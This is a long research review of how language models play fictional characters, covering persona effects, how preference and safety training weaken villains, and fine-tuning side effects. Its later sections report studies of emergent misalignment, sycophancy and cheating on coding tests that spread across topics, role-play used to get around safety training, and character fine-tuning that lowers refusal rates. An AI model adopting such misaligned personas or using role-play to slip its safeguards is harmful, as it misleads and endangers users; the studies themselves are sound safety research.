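The researchers also had GPT-5.5 replay all forty stories without profiles at any point. These replays differed more from the originals on two of the four measures, by about half a point each. The two measures were how eventful the story was and how close it came to settling its conflict. None of these replays ended with a goal achieved. So the profiles moved the stories towards an ending, though not far enough to reach one. No other model had a full set of replays without profiles.

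Some of the caution may come from the instructions. Every character's prompt allows hesitation, waiting and de-escalation if they are what the character would do, and includes the instruction "Never add drama for its own sake." The researchers didn't try a prompt that encouraged decisive action. They also used GPT-5.6 Sol to run every world, so if that model tends to let plans come to nothing, it would have stalled all six casts.

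The judge is a smaller worry. On every kind of label in the decision analysis, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another, or better, but the annotators were the researchers themselves. On a sample that overrepresented disagreements between profile and default, efficacy was 0.18 using the human labels and 0.25 using the judge's, so the judge's labels may slightly overstate the effect of profiles.

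A bigger gap is that the simulation isn't compared with people playing the same game. An author plans an ending, but nobody in the simulation is responsible for one. Human improvisers might also argue in Isolde's hallway until they ran out of time.

A dispute about a related claim shows how much such a baseline matters. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20–32% of pairs of answers expressing different ideas still passed the original similarity threshold, apparently because both answered the same request. Some extra similarity remained, but we can't tell how unusual it is without human answers to the same requests.

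Other work on fiction also reports a cooler tone, but not stalling. In one example from *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a painter wakes after an uncanny episode. Emotionally charged narration made up 49% of a human writer's continuation, 42% of a base model's and 17% of one by a model trained with reinforcement learning. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) found that models writing a whole story alone resolve uncertainty too early. The stalling, in which a cast of models never reaches the ending, is therefore probably due in large part to splitting the story among characters who each pursue their own goals.

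Models are not cautious in every setting. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B, with no persona, on a task of foraging for food near a predator. The model chose safer spots than people did, and its choices varied less. But in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, and none of them ever chose accommodation or withdrawal in 21 games.

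In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won 75% of those with one, shifting from apparent passivity to calculated escalation. The willingness w depends on the history as well as the act, so a model that lets Tom drive away on an ordinary evening might take his keys if the road in the scene had just iced over.

### Model, persona or story

Several earlier experiments suggested that the choice of model can matter more than the persona. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) simulated teams of American officials handling a crisis near Taiwan. Describing everyone on a team as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no statistically significant difference to what the team did. But GPT-3.5 was more likely than GPT-4 or GPT-4o to fire on Chinese vessels.

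The set-up probably hid some of the personas' effect, since one model wrote the whole team's discussion and the team members rarely disagreed. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a simpler crisis between two leaders, each with a separate persona. Making them doves or hawks did change how often armed conflict broke out, across 20 runs of each combination.

Hu and Collier found that the same information about a person helped some models and not others. When models predicted how toxic people would find certain tweets, Llama 2 70B's predictions explained 17% of the variation in ratings without a persona and 40% with one. GPT-4's predictions explained 56% without a persona and 53% with one, so switching to GPT-4 improved the predictions more than adding a persona to Llama 2 70B did.

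*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) simulated five towns for 15 days with the same roles, such as scientist and conflict mediator, and the same starting conditions. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth ran on a mixture. The outcomes ranged from stable government by deliberation to the collapse of the entire population. Chance could explain part of the difference, since there was only one town for each model. A job title also gives a model much less to act on than Sela's profile does.

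In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) ran 214 simulations of a social network and rotated which model played which persona. With two models in a network, the model behind an account explained 10.2% of the variation in how many comments its posts received, and the persona explained 8.6%. With four models, the figures were 31.7% and 5.6%. Comments measure how others react to a character, not what the character chooses, so this is mainly evidence about style. A classifier identified the model from the wording 92% of the time, but the persona only 33% of the time.

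The kind of story also affects behaviour. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three games with the same structure and types of action, presented as a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a theft in a mansion. Three models played them with ten personas. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in how often players read documents, talked to people or ran tests as the persona did. Players talked most in the outbreak game and read most in the computer game, whatever their persona.

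Yet within a single game, the outbreak investigation, Llama 3.1 70B's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. The games used ten learning styles as personas, and a set that included Isolde and Sela would probably have explained more of the variation in results. Any ranking of model, persona and story by influence depends on how much the models, personas and stories in the experiment differ.

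None of these experiments tested a character trained into the weights, and *ANIMASK* leaves open whether fine-tuning would move the limits it reports. In the paper's formula, a profile can only change q and has to outweigh whatever w the model already has. Training on scenes in which Mara takes the keys could raise w itself.

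## How safety and reasoning training weaken some characters

Post-training teaches a model which replies people prefer and which requests to refuse, so it probably largely determines how willing the model is to depict a given act. The effect is easiest to see in villains, whose profiles call for lies, threats and selfish choices, all of which developers train the Assistant to avoid.

### Fame, format and morality

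*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* tested three things that might make a character hard to play: whether the model already knows the character, the layout of the profile, and the character's morals. The study used 109 characters from 34 well-known films, series and animations, and 102 characters that a model had invented. Each of the 211 characters had a profile of about 600 words, organized into the same 28 fields, and a second version with the same content in continuous prose.

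GPT-4o rated each character's morality from 1 to 10, and a rating of 5 or below counted as immoral. This gave 106 moral and 105 immoral characters. On a sample of 40 profiles, GPT-4o's labels matched the majority view of three human annotators 90% of the time. Five open models then played the characters on PersonaGym and CoSER.

| Comparison | PersonaGym (1 to 5) | CoSER (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
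| Famous or invented | Differences of 0.07 or less | Invented characters 1.7 to 4.5 higher |
| Headed fields or prose | Differences of 0.07 or less | Differences of 2.5 or less, in both directions |
| Moral or immoral | Moral characters 0.20 to 0.35 higher | Moral casts 5.9 to 9.2 higher |

The advantage for invented characters on CoSER was statistically significant in only one of the five models, but the gap between moral and immoral characters was significant in all five on both tests.

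The results for fame and layout apply only to full profiles. ChatHaruhi reports that a famous name still helps a great deal when the prompt is one line long. But when a profile has 600 good words about Mara, it matters little that she isn't in any model's training data or whether the profile uses headings.

The size of the gap between moral and immoral characters is less certain than its direction. On PersonaGym, the toxicity rubric accounts for part of the gap. On CoSER, the researchers counted a scene as immoral if at least two of its three characters were, so those figures describe casts rather than individual characters. Human raters scored moral characters 0.13 to 0.21 points higher out of five in interviews and 0.24 to 0.50 points higher in scenes, but only one person rated each sample.

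### Rewriting the same character

Immoral characters might score lower for reasons unrelated to their morals, such as coming from more complicated stories. To check this, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 reverse the character's morals in each profile while keeping the profile's length, level of detail and the character's personal attributes. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 then played the rewritten characters.

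On CoSER, rewriting moral characters as immoral lowered scores by 22.2 points with Qwen and 19.9 with DeepSeek, while rewriting immoral characters as moral raised them by only 3.5 and 1.8. Rewriting probably does some damage itself, for example by leaving contradictions in the profile. If that damage is the same in both directions, it lowered scores by about 9 points in each model, and the change in morals shifted them by about 13 points in Qwen and 11 in DeepSeek. These rough estimates are not far from the 8.4 and 9.2 points that separated the original moral and immoral characters. Swapping personal attributes between famous and invented characters changed scores by about one point at most.

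The researchers also reversed a single field at a time. Moral characters given an immoral goal, with everything else unchanged, lost 12.1 points in Qwen and 14.7 in DeepSeek. This result is discouraging because these are the closest this study comes to mixed characters. The contradiction between the goal and the rest of the profile can't fully explain the drop, because immoral characters given a moral goal are just as contradictory, and they scored slightly higher than before.

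### Where in training the gap grows

Copies of OLMo 3.1 32B from successive stages of its post-training are available, which allows a more direct test of the cause. The table gives CoSER scores for moral and immoral casts after each stage, with the fidelity part shown separately.

| Stage | Overall: moral | Overall: immoral | Gap | Fidelity: moral | Fidelity: immoral | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
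| SFT | 19.7 | 15.4 | 4.5 | 15.9 | 13.4 | 2.4 |
| DPO | 25.4 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 16.7 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 26.8 | 20.3 | 6.5 | 15.2 | 7.6 | 7.7 |

DPO cut fidelity in immoral casts almost in half. The overall score for these casts still rose because their storylines improved so much, so a developer looking only at that score would have missed the loss.

The likely reason is the pairs of replies that DPO learns from. If people tend to prefer the kinder reply, training makes the unkind one less probable, even in scenes where it would be in character. The preferred reply to someone who has been hurt probably contains an apology, so Mara's evasion would be the rejected reply.

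The evidence comes from one family of models, and DPO can't be the only cause of the gap, which was already 4.5 points before DPO. The researchers suggest that immoral profiles may also be harder to play because they contain more conflict and manipulation. The comparison also doesn't separate examples meant to make the model safe from those meant to make it helpful.

The losses are larger in some parts of the profile than in others. The researchers labelled each part as moral or immoral separately, then measured how scores changed as more characters in a scene were labelled immoral in that part. Scores fell most steeply for motivations, especially goals and morality, less steeply for abilities and relationships, and stayed fairly stable for personality traits such as extraversion. Extraversion is a simple trait, but a goal shows mainly in what a character chooses to do, so post-training seems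 to do the most harm to the parts of a character that are already hardest to convey.

Telling Qwen3-8B more insistently to stay in character didn't solve the problem. Scores for immoral casts rose from 18.9 to 19.7, but scores for moral casts fell from 24.9 to 23.3.

### Selfish characters and subtle villains

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used four levels of morality instead of a division into moral and immoral, which doesn't show where the difficulty begins. Each level had 200 characters from CoSER's novels. They gave each model a profile and a scene, told it that it was an expert actor, and had an LLM judge deduct points for lapses.

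| Level | Description | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Paragon | Virtuous and selfless, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | Well-meaning, with faults or doubtful methods | 3.14 |
| Egoist | Puts their own interests first, without necessarily wishing harm | 2.71 |
| Villain | Sets out to hurt people, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

Most of the fall comes between the flawed and the selfish characters. Going from selfishness to outright malice costs little more.

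Yi and colleagues attribute the fall to safety training, and their analysis of individual traits offers some support. Characters with negative traits lost slightly more points on average (3.41) than those with neutral (3.23) or positive ones (3.16), and hypocritical, deceitful and selfish villains were among the worst played. But loyal characters lost between 3.42 and 3.74 points at all four levels, more than manipulative ones, even though developers don't train models to avoid loyalty. The measure counts every fault in the portrayal of a character who has the trait, so it can't show that the trait caused them. Loyalty may be hard to play because it depends on who else is in the scene.

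The ranking of models is also weak evidence that safety training makes models worse at playing villains. Claude models ranked lower for villains than for general chat, which Yi and colleagues attribute to Claude's strong safety training. But they didn't measure how much safety training each model had received, and Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 both played villains worse than any Claude model they tested. Newer models have since replaced all of these models.

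A model can fail to portray a villain by replacing cunning with open hostility. In one scene, Maeve, a cunning fairy queen, wants to get into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious king. In the novel, she tries to seduce him by changing her shape to resemble other women. Claude Opus 4.1 had her call him an "arrogant fool"; he threatened her, and the scene became a shouting match. GLM-4.6, which came first in the villain ranking, wrote a tense exchange of smiles and provocations.

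The model replaced a complex trait with a simple one, open aggression. To play a manipulator, a model has to keep what the character wants separate from what she says for the whole scene. Some results for individual villains fit this explanation. Francis Begbie, the violent and impulsive bully of *Trainspotting*, lost only 1.29 points, while Kate, the cold manipulator of *East of Eden*, lost 3.70.

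### Choosing against the role's own values

Testing a model's choices makes it harder for the model to do well on tone alone. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) started with about 8,000 one-sentence descriptions of people, mostly defined by a job, hobby or family role. GPT-4o expanded each description into a profile and wrote a scene, a set of ethical values and a role value that conflicted with them. It then turned each conflict into three dilemmas of increasing difficulty, 23,871 in total. For each dilemma, the model being tested chose one of two options and explained why.

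Seventeen models followed the role's value in 13% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 59% (GPT-4.1) of dilemmas, with a median of 38%. The rates were similar for harder dilemmas. Lai and colleagues conclude that models fall back on ordinary morality even when the role calls for something else.

The design of the conflicts weakens that conclusion. One role is a community leader who reports local problems and mediates disputes, but her assigned value is to "champion individual autonomy and personal gain over communal considerations". An influential resident threatens to withdraw support unless she puts his demands first. If the model has her refuse, she violates her assigned value but acts as her job would suggest. In cases like hers, the test measures whether the model follows one line that contradicts the rest of the profile.

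Qwen2.5 7B had the character refuse, even when prompted to reason step by step. After fine-tuning on similar dilemmas, it had her give in. Fine-tuning can evidently change a choice that step-by-step reasoning didn't, at least on dilemmas like those in the training data.

### What this means for mixed characters

Mara would probably count as moral if characters were split into moral and immoral, and as flawed but good on the four-level scale. Scores barely fall at that level, so she would be easy to play if only overall morality mattered.

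But the researchers who used the two-way split acknowledge that it may miss antiheroes and morally ambiguous people, and Mara's overall rating is a poor guide to her scenes with Tom. In those scenes she puts protecting herself from shame ahead of her son, which is closer to how an egoist behaves. A model could still get a high average score if it played her patience with strangers perfectly and softened only the moments when she should withhold an apology.

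None of these studies tested a character who treats one person worse than everyone else, so this is a prediction. It fits *ANIMASK*'s finding that models make harsh characters milder. It is also a reason to test Mara in the few scenes where ordinary kindness would contradict her profile, and to score those scenes separately.

### How training on right answers filters style

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers could weaken characters regardless of their morals. A program that checks maths answers, for example, doesn't score the voice a solution is written in, but some voices lead to correct answers more often than others, so training could favour those voices.

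Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, turn this idea into a formula. Let p(s) be the probability that the original model answers a problem in style s, and let μ(s) be the chance that an answer in that style is correct. After ideal training, the new probability is

p′(s) ∝ p(s) · [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) · μ(s)],

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. A smaller β means a weaker penalty.

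Suppose a model answers a problem in a textbook voice half the time and in a small child's voice the other half. Its answers are correct 90% of the time in the textbook voice and 30% of the time in the child's. With β at 0.5, the bracket equals 6.75 for the textbook voice and 2.92 for the child's. Training therefore raises the textbook voice's share of answers from 50% to 70%, even though the reward didn't depend on the voice.

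In this example, the filter can never raise the plain voice above 75%, however weak the penalty. If both voices were equally accurate, the filter would change nothing, so Mara's dry wit is at risk only if joking leads to mistakes. The formula assumes that a persona affects only the style of an answer and that style can be separated from reasoning, which Oh and colleagues describe as a simplification.

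Other research also suggests that reinforcement learning can reduce the variety of a model's output. *Echo Chamber* (2025) describes small models pre-trained on data that included maths solutions from several datasets. In one case, 62% of a model's solutions initially resembled one dataset and 28% another. Reinforcement learning moved the model almost entirely to the less common style before it had gone through the training problems once. The models usually, but not always, settled on the most accurate style. According to *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), a more general reason for the loss of variety is that each round of training tends to make the model more confident in its output.

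But training can leave a model with more than one style. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to use different strategies for different types of problem. A model might likewise keep one voice for maths and another for fiction.

### Adding personas to the maths problems

Oh and colleagues tested the effect on characters by training copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same school maths problems with different methods. These included supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, standard reinforcement learning, and their own method, PerMix-RLVR, which adds a randomly chosen persona to the system prompt before each problem during reinforcement learning. The reward still depended only on the answer. They then ran PersonaGym with 16 personas, including a carpenter, a lawyer and a kindergartener.

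| Training | Consistency | Linguistic habits | Expected action | Action justification | Toxicity control | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.19 | 2.44 | 2.69 | 2.59 | 2.91 | 2.76 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.53 | 2.31 | 2.38 | 2.03 | 2.72 | 2.39 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 3.06 | 2.13 | 2.84 | 2.66 | 3.25 | 2.79 |
| With personas mixed in | 3.41 | 2.44 | 2.97 | 2.53 | 3.03 | 2.87 |

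Standard reinforcement learning lowered the scores for linguistic habits and consistency, as a filter on style would. The other three scores rose, so the average barely changed. The differences are also small. If the published scores are averages of 32 ratings, as they appear to be, with two judges each rating every persona once, the fall in consistency from 3.19 to 3.06 is a total of four rating points.

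Supervised fine-tuning on plain solutions did far more damage. When GPT-5 mini first rewrote the solutions in the voice of an assigned persona, consistency after fine-tuning was 3.31, higher than in the base model. The harm therefore seems to come more from the plain style of the solutions than from learning maths.

This may also explain why mixing personas into the training prompts helps. The training doesn't reward the model for staying in character, but the model practices answering with a persona in the prompt, and the penalty for diverging from the original model now applies to those answers too.

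Oh and colleagues also compared how much the answers of two released models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B, resembled a kindergartener's. A judge found Llama's answer closer in 50% of pairs and Qwen's closer in 33%, with the rest tied. They link this result to Qwen's reinforcement learning. But the models come from different companies and differ in size and in nearly everything else about their training, so the comparison provides very little evidence about the cause.

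Early reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, had a poor reputation for role-play. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025) reports weak results for OpenAI's o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and attributes them to reasoning, which made the characters speak less in their own style. The effect was much smaller in the later models Yi and colleagues tested. Turning reasoning on in seven of them changed the average score by at most 0.05 at any moral level. In OLMo, the final stage of reinforcement learning raised the overall scores of both moral and immoral casts, so preference training looks like the larger problem.

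A reward can also check something other than a maths answer. *Character-R1* (2026) introduced checkable rewards for role-play, so that training would favour replies that suit the character.

### The case for limits

Developers have good reasons to restrict what a character will do. Users have long exploited role-play to get around a model's safety training, and *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) cites early research in which negative personas made models considerably more toxic.

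Fine-tuning on characters can also weaken a model's refusals. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 8B for each of 95 characters. The original model refused 98% of a standard set of harmful requests, while the copies refused 75% on average. The copy fine-tuned as Queen Catherine refused 94%, but the one fine-tuned as Freddy Krueger, the killer from *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 24%.

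In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised the share of villains' dialogue in a training set from zero to half. The model's scores for knowledge of its characters and their style rose steadily, while its scores for avoiding offensive and biased content fell. The paper illustrates the danger with a chatbot playing the Joker that gives detailed instructions for making a bomb.

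Those instructions would work outside the story, no matter who gives them. Maeve's attempt at seduction and Mara's question about the boiler give the reader nothing to misuse. In principle, a developer could block usable instructions like those without blocking content like Maeve's and Mara's.

Some evidence suggests that a model can play characters well and stay safe. Across ten characters, a training method that Zhao and colleagues designed to protect refusals kept the refusal rate at 93%, against 76% with ordinary fine-tuning, with similar role-play scores. The decoding method in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* made the portrayal of immoral characters more faithful, while a safety classifier still flagged fewer than 1% of their lines. Neither result is conclusive, because a determined user could draw more harmful responses from a convincing villain than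 a fixed test does, and a manipulative character might influence someone over weeks without writing a line that a classifier would flag.

Broad limits weaken many fictional characters besides villains. Yi and colleagues drew their test from a collection of more than 54,000 character portrayals, of which 2.6% were villains and 27.5% were egoists. Most of the characters that models play badly are therefore ordinary selfish people, and novels and games need them in scenes where nobody is in danger.

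## What fine-tuning changes beyond the character

Fine-tuning a model on Freddy Krueger's lines made it sound like him, but also made it refuse far fewer harmful requests. How much refusals fell depended on the model. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned three models on ten characters, average refusal rates across three sets of harmful requests fell from 95% to 73% in Llama 3 8B, from 94% to 81% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 98% to 91% in Gemma 2 9B.

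Side effects like this are possible with any character, because a set of examples doesn't determine which rule a model learns. Suppose a developer trains a model on fifty scenes in which Tom mentions a missed birthday and Mara offers to repair something. The model might learn a phrase, and bring up boilers in every conversation. It might learn a habit limited to one topic, so that Mara never apologises for missing a birthday but immediately apologises for missing Tom's wedding. Or it might learn the personality of someone who can't admit fault, and defend its own mistakes when helping a user with a spreadsheet. All three would fit the scenes about equally well.

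A trait under-generalises if the model doesn't show it where the character would. It over-generalises if the model shows it where the character wouldn't, or when the model isn't playing the character at all.

### A verbal habit that escaped its character

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case of over-generalisation in a commercial product. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, which a system prompt described as playful and wise. OpenAI trained it by rewarding replies that suited the personality, but the reward turned out to be higher for replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

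The prompt still strongly affected how often the word appeared. Nerdy replies were 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", making the word roughly 80 times as frequent in them as elsewhere. OpenAI suspects that the habit then spread because some of the model's own replies were used in later training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Developers who train characters on generated dialogue could create the same feedback loop with mentions of Mara's boiler.

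### How bad code became a bad character

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that such answers made up 20% of replies to eight selected questions and 6% of replies to a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course, so the models seemed to learn from the apparent intent behind the code.

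Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same result by training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into separate features, to see what the training had changed. The feature that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour responds, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm, including in fan fiction. Strengthening the first feature in the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues traced similar features in four open models to web documents about villains and domination (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026).

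Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the characters a model knows from pre-training would plausibly give bad advice. Strengthening such a character quickly lowers the training loss, but it also strengthens the character's other traits. If this is right, training on Mara's evasions could strengthen whichever familiar character evades apologies most, perhaps a cold or dishonest mother.

Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5 14B give this explanation some support. He identified a small set of directions in the activations that distinguished reckless speakers from careful ones, and removed them throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the intervention may have blocked learning more generally. In a separate comparison, training on the code framed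 as educational led to at least as many misaligned answers (4.5–8.0%) as training on the plain insecure code (1.8–5.2%), so the contrast in the original study evidently doesn't hold in every model.

The damage can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misaligned answers by training the model on about 120 examples of secure code. They caution that other kinds of misbehaviour may be harder to remove.

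### Predicting the spread from one topic to another

Training on a character directly has similar effects. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two models on evil, sycophantic or fabricated answers about a single subject, such as health. The trait also appeared in the models' advice on careers and cars, though evil carried over less strongly than sycophancy and fabrication.

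In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues looked for a formula that predicts how far a trait will spread. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to be either unsafe or sycophantic. They trained the unsafe models on bad advice about medicine or extreme sports, and also tested them on subjects such as cooking and DIY. They trained the sycophantic models on legal or medical conversations and tested them on new ones about finance, security and sport. An LLM judge counted how often the trait appeared.

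If p_in is the rate in the trained topic and p_out the rate in another topic, the results roughly follow

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The slope β describes how closely the rate in the new topic follows the rate in the trained one, and α shifts the line up or down.

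For unsafe medical advice spreading to DIY, β was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the model's first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If α is zero and the model gives unsafe medical advice 90% of the time, which corresponds to 1.28, then the first slope gives 1.28 × 0.63 = 0.81, and the model would give unsafe DIY advice 79% of the time. The second slope gives 1.28 × 0.37 = 0.47, or 68% of the time. The table has more examples, also with α at zero.

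| Rate in the trained topic | Rate elsewhere, β = 1 | Rate elsewhere, β = 0.63 | Rate elsewhere, β = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 21% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 79% | 68% |
| 99% | 99% | 93% | 81% |

The top row shows that a shallow slope doesn't always mean less spread. Mukherjee and colleagues claim a benefit from training later layers only once the model has learned the behaviour well.

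When the researchers trained all the layers, the usual settings barely changed the slope. A lower learning rate or fewer training steps moved a model down the same line, so the trait spread less mainly because the model had learned it less well. Using LoRA, or changing how strongly training penalises large weights, shifted the slope by at most 0.13 in the largest model. Training only the last three layers lowered the slope by a median of 0.28, and the researchers don't know why. Steering the activations at different depths didn't produce the same pattern, so the explanation isn't simply that the trait is stored in a particular layer.

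The line relating sycophancy on one subject to sycophancy on others had a slope (β) close to 1, whichever layers were trained. A model that flattered users in 90% of its replies about legal questions did so about as often on other subjects.

The formula is more useful for some traits and models than for others. When the researchers predicted a model's results from those of the other four, the line explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. For one pair of topics, OLMo 3 7B had a slope of 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. A developer would therefore need to test a model before relying on a prediction about it.

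### When a trait stays with its prompt

A trait can also spread from one system prompt to another, as the habit of mentioning goblins did. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested when this happens. They taught Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user and cheating on coding tests. They trained a separate copy of each model for each behaviour under each of 15 system prompts, making 120 models.

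They measure "narrowness" as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. If a model avoided apologies in 80% of replies with Mara's prompt and an average of 30% with other prompts, its narrowness would be 50 percentage points.

Before training, the researchers also measured how far each prompt moved the model from its default persona. They ran 10,000 web texts through the model with the prompt and without it, and compared the average activations. Behaviours learned under prompts far from the default stayed more closely tied to those prompts. The correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. (The paper's abstract has this backwards, and links narrowness to similarity.)

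The proposed explanation is that the default persona influences every other persona the model plays. Training under a prompt close to the default changes the default persona itself, so the trained behaviour appears in every persona. Training under a prompt far from the default mostly changes only the persona that prompt produces.

Correlation alone wouldn't establish this, so the researchers moved a prompt closer to the default and trained again. They first used ordinary web text to teach Qwen to respond under a "Playful Mentor" prompt as it would with no prompt. They then taught it to cheat under that prompt, and narrowness was about zero instead of 18.5 points. Making Playful Mentor imitate other characters also broadened the cheating, but less.

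Earlier fine-tuning also affects how far a new trait spreads. When Qwen learned to mention goblins with no system prompt and then learned flattery under other prompts, the narrowness of the flattery fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. A developer who fine-tunes a model that someone else has already fine-tuned may therefore see a trait spread more than expected.

Mara is very different from the Assistant, so training with her full profile in the prompt should mostly limit her habits to when the model is playing her. *Open Character Training* leaves the prompt out so that the character appears in every context. If training ties Mara's evasions to the exact text of her profile, though, they may weaken when a writer revises it.

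Developers can also use the training data to confine a trait to certain prompts. Su and colleagues trained a model on 500 bad replies to prompts containing a cue word and 500 normal replies to the same prompts without it. The trait then appeared with the cue and stayed near its original level otherwise. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* penalizes the model during training when its replies without a system prompt move away from the original model's. With this penalty, Qwen trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" did so in 4.5% of replies under other prompts, compared with 39.4% without the penalty. Under the training prompt, the rate rose slightly, from 56% to 61%.

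### Playing anyone else afterwards

Even if Mara's traits don't leak, training a model to play her might make it worse at playing other people. The most relevant evidence is Costa and Vicente's *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), although they trained models on code and advice instead of characters. They fine-tuned four large models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, on insecure code, and a second copy of each on secure code. Every version then played 100 people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and answered a 30-item morality questionnaire ten times in each role.

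Robustness here is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of repeated answers to the same question in the same role. It fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, which means the standard deviation quadrupled, and by 60% after training on secure code, which means it became two and a half times as large. If answers hardly vary at first, a small change can produce a large percentage, so the changes may be less serious than these figures suggest.

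After training on secure code, answers that varied mostly moved by one point on the six-point scale, while after training on insecure code they more often moved by two or more. GPT-4o's answers ranged over at least four points for 109 of 3,000 combinations of person and question after the insecure code, compared with 2 after the secure code and none before training. For example, the tour guide could strongly agree that children should respect authority, then disagree when asked again.

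GPT-4o's answers also became more extreme. The share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code and to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. On a personality questionnaire, only insecure code made the answers more extreme, but both versions again became much less stable. None of the four models showed a clear loss on a general knowledge test, so a developer who tested only knowledge would have missed these changes.

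Costa and Vicente think the training damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct, which they call "persona-model collapse". In one model, they found that the activations for 1,000 people varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code, mainly in the last layers. Training on secure code also had a large effect, which suggests that much of the instability comes from fine-tuning itself. The training may also have been too aggressive, since Qwen3's coherence score on ordinary open questions fell from 98.8 to 45.6 out of 100 after training on secure code.

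Robustness fell less when the learning rate was one-twentieth as high and the batches were larger. Fine-tuning on good medical advice lowered it by 26% in two Qwen models, and fine-tuning on three harmful datasets lowered it by 38–47%. The data also changed, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the settings.

A model trained only on Mara might therefore play a merchant or tour guide less consistently than it did before. This matters most for a service that uses one set of weights for all its characters. A developer who stores Mara's training in separate LoRA matrices can remove them before the model plays another character. Training on many characters could instead improve consistency. Oh and colleagues found that training on maths solutions written in assigned voices improved it slightly, while training on plain solutions lowered it.

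### From villains and flatterers to Mara

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) comes closest to studying an ordinary character. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin, and typical people of various periods, then tested beliefs that were common at the time but are now known to be false. One of Darwin's was that light travels through a substance called the aether. They had the model state such a belief, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the belief, and used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, to estimate how far the model represented the belief as true.

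| Training | Stood by its false claims | Reasoned from them | Shift towards "true" (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 300 answers in character | 14% | 35% | 0.05 |
| *Open Character Training* | 62% | 70% | 0.12 |
| Harmful data, as in emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | 0.28 |

The last row covers different claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, so it is only loosely comparable to the other two. The SFT models identified themselves as their characters 98% of the time, but they usually gave up the characters' beliefs under mild pressure, often while still speaking in character. Some of this could be good acting, because a careful scientist might well reconsider when told that experts disagree. Good acting is a weaker explanation for why the models reasoned from the beliefs only about a third of the time.

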